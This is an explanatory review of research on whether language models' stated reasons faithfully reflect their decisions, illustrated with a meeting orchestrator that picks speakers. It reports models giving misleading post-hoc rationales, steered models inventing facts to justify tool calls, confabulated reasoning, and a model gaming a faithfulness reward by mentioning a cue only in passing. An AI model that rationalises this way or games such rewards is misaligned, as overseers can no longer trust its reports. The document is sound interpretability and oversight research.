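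Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a test. A model answers a question and explains its answer. An observer sees the question and answer, then predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question, the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it. The model then answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each prediction was right.

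An observer who is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. They call the result the normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanation removes 30% of the observer's errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation made no difference to accuracy, and a negative gain means it made the observer's predictions less accurate.

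The test covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of questions about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, each pair described real or realistic cases that differed in at most two features. Five language models served as observers, and four of them were also among the 18 tested.

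Explanations from all 18 models made observers more accurate. The gain, as a share of the possible improvement, ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also fairly small. For GPT-5.2, observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of about 35%. Larger models' explanations helped more within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

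Explanations helped partly by correcting the observers' tendency to overestimate how often the model would change its answer. Without explanations, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the pairs where the answer had stayed the same, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest observers had less to correct and improved by about 5 percentage points, while the other three improved by 11 or 12.

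The gain also varied with the subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, every Gemma 3 model had a negative gain, so observers predicted its answers better without its explanations. Choosing a speaker resembles the dilemmas in that the model has to favour one person over another without a correct answer to guide it. Results from medical records may therefore overstate how much an orchestrator's explanations help predict its choices.

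### Another model's explanation is almost as useful

An explanation might help an observer even if it contains no special information about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. They used the three best models from each family.

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
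|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences don't match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

In every model family, a model's own explanation was better than another model's, by more than chance would produce. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But explanations from a model that had no information about the first one except its answer produced roughly nine-tenths of the same gain. Most of an explanation's value therefore seems to come from content that any capable model would produce about the case.

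One of their examples suggests what the remaining tenth may consist of. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason, whereas Claude cited her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted both models' answers correctly when they saw each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

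This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.2 observed its own decision process. It may tend to treat a short stay as important both when it predicts and when it explains, so its explanation fits its choices without being a report of them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested for privileged knowledge in a different way and found none. When two models were trained on the same data about the behaviour of one of them, the other predicted that behaviour equally well.

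A developer can run the same comparison on an orchestrator. One observer reads the orchestrator's reason for choosing Ana, another reads a reason that a different model wrote for the same choice, and both predict who will get the turn in a similar transcript. If their predictions are equally accurate, the orchestrator's reason adds nothing to what an outsider could have written. This would be a practical version of the check Wang proposed for ruling out a mere narrator.

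### Helpful on average, wrong in a particular case

In 5–15% of cases, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

One such case was a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose to swerve. An observer who relied on the explanation would have predicted that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar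 explanation and made the same switch. Each model answered each version only once, so some of this could be random variation, but the same switch in two models makes that less likely.

The average gain can still be positive when such cases occur. In the invented formula for the planning meeting, a longer wait does raise a speaker's chance of being chosen. If the orchestrator always gives a long wait as its reason and an observer believes it, the observer predicts Ben on a turn when he has waited 12 turns, Ana 2 and Cem 3. Ben is the most likely choice on that turn, with a chance of 0.43 against Ana's 0.39. On the turn in the table, Ben has waited only 6 turns and the observer predicts him again, but his chance is only 0.30. Believing the reason may improve the observer's predictions over the whole meeting, even though the reason is wrong about why Ana got the turn in the table.

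This also explains how Freedman and Toni's results can fit with those of Mayne and colleagues. Freedman and Toni asked for the single most important attribute, so naming the second most important one counted as a mismatch. Mayne and colleagues allowed full explanations, which could help an observer by mentioning several relevant factors, even without ranking them correctly. The Qwen 3 models' explanations averaged 135 words, far longer than the single sentence an orchestrator usually gives.

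*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) scores each case individually. It counts a reasoning trace as actively helpful if an observer predicts the new answer correctly with the trace but incorrectly from the original answer alone. A developer could score each logged reason this way and read the ones that misled observers.

For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations were more useful to observers than the full reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long. But Young found that traces are much more likely than final answers to mention a planted hint. A developer might therefore give observers the short explanations and keep the traces to look for unusual influences.

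### Choosing fair test cases

The result depends heavily on how the counterfactual transcript differs from the original. If both transcripts in every pair list the participants in the same order, the observer never has to predict the effect of reordering the names. A stated reason that omits list order could then score very well even if the orchestrator's choices depend on it. Some pairs should therefore change the order, and others should vary waiting time, the topic and who has just mentioned whom.

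Chance also limits how well an observer can do. On the turn in the table, even someone who knew the exact scores could only predict Ana and be right 49% of the time. If an observer without the reason is right on 40% of such turns, the largest possible gain is (0.49 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.15, so a gain of 0.10 would be quite good. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models by having them answer the same questions repeatedly. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the measured gains were about 35%, so randomness explained only part of the shortfall.

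The test also works poorly when the stated reason is that the choice was arbitrary, which might often be the honest reason for an orchestrator to give. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing the first case arbitrarily, only because the prompt required a choice. An observer can't predict a single choice from that reason, and one more answer from the model can't show whether it was true. The developer would have to run the same case many times and check whether the choices were spread evenly.

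The results also depend on who the observer is. A language model can predict choices without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns, and people may benefit less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Persuasive but irrelevant details sometimes led people to abandon correct predictions. Similarly, an organiser who reads the orchestrator's reasons might feel that she understands it much better, yet predict its choices hardly any better.

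### Prediction is not a description of the process

Hong and Roth also compared explanations that models wrote after answering with reasoning that they wrote first. Both helped language-model observers predict new answers by about the same amount. With the weaker observer, accuracy rose by an average of 31.5 percentage points for the after-the-fact explanations and 30.2 points for the reasoning. With the stronger one, it rose by 15.6 and 14.9 points. The explanations written afterwards cannot have helped produce the original answers, so Hong and Roth don't claim that a useful explanation faithfully describes the model's internal process.

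An orchestrator's stated reason could be useful in the same way. "Because she has not been heard much" might predict many choices because quiet people often get the turn, whatever produces that pattern. That may be enough for Cem if he wants to know when his turn is likely to come, but a developer who wants to change the pattern needs to know what produces it.

Explanations may also lose their usefulness for the choices people most want to understand. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to search other models' responses for unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake or a comedy that turned dark, and then asked those models why they had behaved that way. The explanations did not help five observers, ranging from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8, predict the effects of changes to the prompt.

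Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differed. Mayne and colleagues' tasks, such as sorting patients or employees into two groups, involved a short list of features, whereas Karvonen and colleagues used long, open-ended prompts. Karvonen and colleagues also selected surprising behaviour, for which a sensible-sounding explanation is probably less likely to be right. An orchestrator chooses from a short list of speakers but bases its choice on a long conversation. People are also more likely to ask for a reason when a choice surprises them.

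One of their cases closely resembles Ana's. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and told it to pick two and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first, and its stated reason in the reasoning trace was that the show was a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs, about as often as if it had chosen two shows at random.

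## Self-reports tested against known preferences, and training to improve them

An orchestrator's stated reasons are hard to check because nobody knows beforehand what drove its choice, and cue tests and regressions only estimate it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular preference. They then ask the model how it chooses and compare its answer with that preference.

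The trained preference has to be one that the model would not guess from common sense. An orchestrator trained to favour quiet people may report that preference only because any sensible moderator would claim it. If the developer instead trains it to favour whoever spoke most recently, a common-sense guess would be wrong, so a correct report must have another source.

### Macbeth's taste in condos

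Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted 100 sets of preferences in GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each set belonged to a character who made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

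score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is the weight on an attribute, and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Suppose Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, with a weight of −60 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light, and two condos differ only in these attributes. A condo with values of 1.0 and 0.2 scores −60 + 8 = −52, and one with values of 0.1 and 0.5 scores −6 + 20 = 14, so Macbeth chooses the second.

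The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices per character. Each example showed the options and which one the character preferred, but not the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

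Finally, the researchers asked each fine-tuned model to consider a decision for a character and report only how heavily it weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind its choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos explains almost none of the result.

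With a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the real ones (0.54² ≈ 0.29). Someone relying on such reports would learn something about the overall pattern but would often be wrong about a particular attribute.

Each choice and each report was made in a fresh conversation with no access to the others. Otherwise, a model that had just picked low ceilings six times in a row could infer the preference from those choices, as any reader could. The same problem arises when a developer asks an orchestrator at the end of a meeting whom it tends to favour, because the orchestrator can count the turns in the transcript.

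### Practice at reporting

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately. They fine-tuned the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. This meant the models could not have memorised the answers. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation the researchers knew of for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80.

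A third experiment comes closer to an ordinary orchestrator, whose habits nobody deliberately trained. It used 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no preferences, so the models had to rely on their existing assumptions when asked, for instance, which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. After training on the earlier characters' weights, the correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

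However, a model can also use common sense to report accurately. If it assumes Valjean would want a cheap cereal, it can use that assumption both to choose and to report. This probably explains much of the accuracy before training, but it explains the improvement less well, because the training examples had random weights. The models may have learned to base their reports on their preferences, or part of the improvement may come from using the scale from −100 to 100 more consistently.

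### Observing a decision or recalling a fact

Researchers disagree about whether such results show introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates two requirements. The first is privileged access, which means that a report depends on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second, monitoring one's own process, is stricter because the model must represent something about its own processing, such as "I am guessing", and base the report on that.

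They consider Plunkett and colleagues' study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, and accept that it deals well with privileged access. But the model's access is privileged only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation. Anyone who can collect many of the model's choices can estimate the weights behind them, as the researchers did.

It is still unknown whether the models monitored their own decision process. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model retrieves when asked. A person can likewise know that they always order fish without observing how they decide. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether their models introspected.

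In a simple case of this kind from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. The model could then answer questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", which it had not been trained on. The paper attributes this to a learned association between prompts and answers. The test allowed only the 50 assigned words as answers, so fine-tuning may also have made the right word more likely regardless of the question.

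Other work finds that models have an advantage in describing themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own internal workings did so more accurately than other models trained on the same task, including more capable ones. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how the models are built, since a model already works in its own internal format and another model has to translate it. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations may have a similar cause. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, but does not take this as evidence that they are aware of their own processing.

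Singh and colleagues also re-examined more direct evidence from earlier experiments, in which researchers altered a model's internal activity to suggest a concept and the model sometimes reported tampering. They added a condition that left the internal activity alone but stated in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported tampering here too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish a changed prompt from altered internal activity. They may have detected that something was unusual without detecting a change in their internal activity.

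A stored fact about the orchestrator's preferences may be enough for an organiser. If the orchestrator correctly reports that it favours recent speakers, the organiser can act on that. But Cem wants to know why he lost one particular turn, and that preference may not have decided it. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could report stable weights, not whether they could tell which attribute decided a given choice.

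### Guessing one's own temperature

A model can also seem to know something about itself when it is only reading its own text. For example, a model can write a sentence and correctly infer from it whether its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software draws each token, was high or low. An earlier paper counted this as a modest form of introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a correct self-report need not come from introspection. A person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly say that they have a fever, but anyone else could learn this from the same reading. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be a process that is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

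They asked four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged the temperature of sentences written at clearly high or low settings. They were no more accurate about their own sentences than about another model's, and no better than chance in either case.

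Reporting the temperature is a particularly hard test because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores for the possible tokens. The network can learn about the setting only from the words that come out. A preference, by contrast, is stored in the network, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a model can report its preferences. It is, however, a reason to doubt an orchestrator's explanations of settings outside the model, such as AutoGen's fallback to the next name in the list.

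### How an accurate report develops inside a model

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the planted-preference experiment on open models so that they could examine the models' internals. They trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Qwen3 models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the planted preferences, but only the largest began to report those preferences accurately.

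Even there, the reports became accurate later than the choices did. In an early saved version of a tuned 32-billion-parameter model, the choices correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but the reports correlated with the choices at only 0.25. In a later version, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report. An orchestrator fine-tuned on a company's past meetings might likewise pick up a habit well before it can describe that habit. The delay did not appear in Google's Gemma 4 models.

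The researchers then looked for what had changed between the two versions. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. They removed parts of the adapter and found that the later version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier. They hypothesize that the information must arrive early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it.

In a 14-billion-parameter model that otherwise could not report its preferences, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports much more accurate. Training only the later layers did not have this effect.

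Atkinson and colleagues also measured how far choosing and reporting relied on the same parts of the adapter, using 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. On a scale from 0 (unrelated patterns) to 1 (identical patterns), the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This is good evidence that accurate reports tend to draw on the same stored information as the choices. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular model's reports are wrong. They suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

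*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary training can produce accurate self-reports that don't depend on the internal signals they describe. The researchers trained models to report simple signals, such as how active a particular neuron was, and the reports were accurate on normal text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to guess the value from the surrounding text.

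Tang and colleagues fixed most of this by also overwriting values during training and teaching the model to report the new value. Its reports then followed the real signal much more closely and held up better on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not carry over to neurons or layers left out of training. The method may also not transfer easily to preferences about speakers, which are far more complex than a single neuron.

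The equivalent check for a preference is to change the preference and see whether the report changes too. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if a cue were removed from the prompt, using correct answers based on the model's behaviour before training. That behaviour shifted slightly during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for quiz questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

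This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. In the constrained model, copying internal activity from one quiz question to another shifted answers and explanations together (correlation 0.89), which suggests that both depended on much the same activity.

### Rewarding a mention only when the factor mattered

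Most orchestrators explain their choice of speaker in a sentence rather than a list of weights. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to mention a factor in their explanation if and only if it had changed their decision. The factor was either a random word inserted in the question or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

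The model answers a question with and without the cue. If the answers differ, the cue counts as influential. The model then receives the version with the cue, along with its own answer, and writes 16 explanations. Software checks each one for the cue. Training gives an explanation a reward of 1 if it mentions an influential cue or leaves out one that made no difference, and 0 otherwise. The cue was influential in half of the examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn the reward only half the time.

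The table shows the correlation between influence and mention, the measure used in the cue tests described earlier. The new tasks were two sets of questions not used in training.

| Model and cue | Before training | After training | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
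| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The improvement carried over to new tasks for opinion cues, strongly for Qwen, but hardly at all for random-word cues. Training on one kind of cue helped little with the other. The highest correlation in those tests was 0.18, for Llama, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which cue Llama was trained on.

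These explanations came after the answer, so post-hoc rationales can evidently be more informative than they usually are. But a model can identify an influence without mentioning it in its explanation. When Cheah and colleagues instead trained models to answer yes or no to whether a cue had changed their decision, Qwen's answers correlated with the truth at about 0.6, yet the models still failed to mention those cues in ordinary explanations. An orchestrator might similarly report, when asked, that list order affected its choice, and still write "because she has not been heard much" as its reason.

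The reward also has a loophole, because it checks only whether the explanation mentions the cue. In one example, Llama changed its answer after the odd word "tutorially" appeared in one of the options. After training, its explanation mentioned in passing that the person would not worry about directions "organized in a tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward, even though it didn't say that the word had changed the answer.

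Cheah and colleagues did not measure the models' task accuracy before and after training, so we don't know whether training reduced it. They found that explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no cue. They identified the influential cues only once, before training, so those labels may have become outdated as the model changed. Guo and colleagues' result suggests that models might still learn to give accurate explanations from old labels, but that study used a different training method.

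*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* applies a related idea to the reasoning traces of much larger models. The training rewards traces that let an observer predict the model's answer to an altered question, and has the model rewrite traces that fail. When the alteration was an inserted cue, a combined score for detecting real influences and avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points out of 100. For more general changes to the question, observers' accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

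The improvement did not extend to cues against an answer. This could be a serious gap in a meeting, where a remark such as "I think we've heard enough from Zoe" may keep Zoe from getting a turn.

### Planting a preference for recent speakers

None of these studies planted a preference about who speaks next. *Why2Speak* (2026) comes closest in subject, but it concerns when to intervene in a conversation and tests a reward for relying on written reasoning. A developer could adapt Plunkett and colleagues' design to plant such a preference fairly easily.

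The developer would invent about 100 moderators and give each one random weights for features such as time since a person last spoke, place in the list and recent mentions by name. One moderator might strongly favour recent speakers, and another people who have waited. Many moderators are needed because, with a single planted preference, a model that guessed between "recent" and "quiet" would be right half the time. The features would have to vary independently across the transcripts, as with any such regression.

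The model would train only on transcripts and the names of the chosen speakers, with no reasons. In a separate context, the developer would then ask how each moderator weighs the features. Here is an invented result for one moderator:

| Feature | Weight in the model's choices | Accurate report | Common-sense report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long time since last speaking | −80 | −50 | 80 |
| High place in the list | 60 | 40 | 0 |
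| Recent mention by name | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Long messages | −40 | 0 | −20 |
| Senior job title | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The accurate report correlates with the real weights at 0.96, even though it misses the effect of long messages. The common-sense report correlates at −0.48, though it would sound better to most people because it favours those who have waited and ignores list order.

The developer should also collect the one-sentence rationale for each choice, because a model that reports its weights correctly may still give a more presentable reason when it picks a speaker. If the moderator favours recent speakers but keeps writing that it chose someone for their long silence, the developer will know the rationale is wrong without inferring the real cause.

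Finally, the developer could retrain some of the moderators on choices with the opposite preference, again without reasons, and ask about their weights once more. If a model still reports the old preference, it is repeating something it learned earlier, and an organiser who updates the orchestrator could not rely on its account of how the new version chooses speakers.

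## Reading the decision from the model's internal activity

An orchestrator that writes 200 words of reasoning before it names Ana may have been going to choose her from the start. Neither the text nor a record of past choices can show whether it was. Researchers can look for the answer in the numbers the model computes as it processes the conversation.

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, usually several thousand long. These lists are the model's internal activity, or activations. Each layer passes its list to the next, and the model turns the last one into probabilities for the next token. Anything the model has computed about who should speak must be somewhere in these numbers, though a fact like "Ana is next" may not be represented by any single number.

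Developers can record this activity only if they run the model on their own hardware, which rules out those whose orchestrator runs on GPT-5 through OpenAI's servers. Most of the studies below used open models, and none tested the choice of a next speaker.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information, such as a coming decision, from a model's internal activity. To build one for Ana, a developer would run the orchestrator on several hundred transcripts and save its internal activity, a list of numbers, at the last token before the reasoning starts. The developer would label each list by whether Ana eventually got the turn, then fit a logistic regression like the one Freedman and Toni fitted to choices between drugs, with the saved numbers as inputs instead of the drugs' attributes. Training the probe doesn't change the orchestrator. A regression with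 thousands of weights can fit almost any set of examples, so the developer would judge the probe only by its predictions on new transcripts.

Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly picked turn that went to Ana gets a higher score than a randomly picked turn that didn't. If the probe gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three turns that went to Ana, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that went to others, there are six pairs to compare. Only 0.4 against 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff between yes and no, which is one reason *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses it to score probes that detect faulty tool calls.

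A high AUROC shows that information about the choice is present, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests that by changing the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes. A common method is to average the activity that precedes each of two choices, and add a multiple of the difference while the model runs:

new activity = old activity + α × (average before "yes" − average before "no")

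The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards "no".

### Tool calls that a probe can predict

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to the yes-or-no decision of whether to call a tool. A tool here is a function, such as a weather service, that the model can use by writing a command. The main tests used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests needed one of the available tools, and others fit none of them.

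Before the models wrote any reasoning, the best probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model changed its decision or the early probe was wrong.

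*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also found that probes could predict whether a model would call a tool. The correlation between predicted and actual decisions was at least 0.4 across many layers and token positions in nearly every model.

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested steering on 100 new examples for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. The table gives the share of decisions that switched at the strongest setting.

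| Model and benchmark | Steered away from a tool call | Steered towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, judging whether statements are true or false. This changed no decisions in any model or benchmark, which is good evidence that the tool-call direction is related to tool calls and that the switches were not random differences between runs. But even the strongest steering left many decisions unchanged, including 89% of GLM's tool calls on When2Call.

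### Could the text alone predict the choice?

A probe may predict a decision because the request makes it predictable. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, and BFCL mixes requests that fit the available tool with requests that don't. A classifier given only the text might predict many of these decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't compare their probe with such a classifier, so it is unclear how much of the 0.90 reflects a decision by the model.

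Text-only classifiers have done well where researchers have compared them with predictions from a model's internal activity. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested predictions of which tool a model would pick. A small text classifier that saw only the request was right 75% of the time, and only one model's internal activity gave better predictions. In *Why2Speak*, probes applied before the model's reasoning were only modestly better than a text-only classifier at predicting when the model would step into a conversation.

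Because of the same problem, an early signal cannot prove that a stated reason is a rationalisation. Ana's silence is visible in the transcript, so the orchestrator's internal activity may represent it before the reasoning begins. If that leads the orchestrator to favour her, a probe could predict her name early. The orchestrator might then write "Ana has not been heard much" and choose her. That reason would be faithful despite the early prediction, because her silence produced both the early leaning and the sentence.

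An early leaning counts against the stated reason only if something other than that reason produced it. A developer could check this by using a probe in the list-order test. If moving Ana's name down the list both lowers the probe's score for her before the model writes any reasoning and changes the final choice, list order probably contributed to the original choice.

### Playing "Baby Shark" by turning up the volume

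In an example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model notes that it has no way to play music and tells the user so. When steered towards a tool call, it still notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but then suggests that the user may want the song and that the volume function must be the way to play it, and sets the volume to 100.

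That trace appears to show a model reasoning its way to a mistake. It gives no sign that researchers had altered the model's internal activity, although this certainly affected the outcome. If researchers steered an orchestrator towards Ana, it might likewise write a sensible case for choosing her.

To see how common such traces were, the researchers had two language models compare each steered response with the unsteered one and sort the difference into one of six categories. The two judges agreed on the category for 161 of the decisions that switched towards a tool call. In 156 of these, the steered model invented facts or user wishes to support the call, or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds.

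When steering pushed models away from tool calls, only 4 of the 88 resulting switches fell into those two categories, while 61 involved long hesitation or wavering between actions. The difference may arise because a model pushed to make a call without a suitable tool or the right details has to invent or ignore something, whereas a model pushed to avoid a call only needs a reason for doubt. In one case, the model decided against searching for a hair salon, reasoning that the user had named the city but not the state.

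The experiment also can't show that the steered models decided first and found reasons afterwards. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the steering direction from activity before the reasoning, but they applied it throughout, including while the model wrote its reasoning and chose its action. The steering could therefore have changed the action by changing the reasoning.

Results with Qwen's reasoning turned off give some support to this alternative. The strongest steering switched 26% to 62% of decisions with reasoning on, but only 18% to 29% with it off. If the trace had no effect on a choice the model had already made, removing it should have made little difference.

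The steered model was also far from its normal state. According to the published formula, α = 1 would shift the average activity before "no tool" to the average before a tool call. The strongest settings were α = 12 and, for GLM on BFCL, α = 30. A model steered this strongly may invent reasons that it wouldn't when choosing normally.

### False premises and conclusions that don't follow

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran similar tests on questions with definite answers. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families that had no special training in reasoning. The models had to reason step by step about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, a conclusion followed from some premises, an action was socially acceptable, or a statement about sports was plausible.

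On three of the four tasks, probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. On the fourth, logical deduction, they scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on this task, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer while writing. Gemma 2 9B is an exception. It gained the most from reasoning on logical deduction, from 65.4% to 89.6% correct, but its probe also had the highest AUROC of the five models.

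Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. The models kept their answers at least 80% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations, so the text was rarely necessary for reaching the same answer. When the researchers instead substituted similar reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms, even though these answers were among the easiest to predict early, with an AUROC of nearly 1. A model can evidently have an answer in advance and still change it because of what the reasoning contains.

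Cox and colleagues predicted two kinds of failure when a model is steered towards the wrong answer, and both occurred. In confabulation, the model states something false that supports the steered answer. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi as implausible, but under steering it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow from them. A steered model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

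Someone reading an orchestrator's log would have to check a stated reason against the transcript to tell that it was confabulated. Non-entailment would be easier to spot, because the model might argue in its trace for Cem to speak next and then name Ana.

Cox and colleagues reasonably argue that confabulation requires working reasoning, since the model has to find a falsehood that fits the answer. But a language model classified only 47 of 200 randomly sampled steered wrong answers as confabulation. It classified 40 as non-entailment. Another 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like damaged reasoning than skilful justification of the answer.

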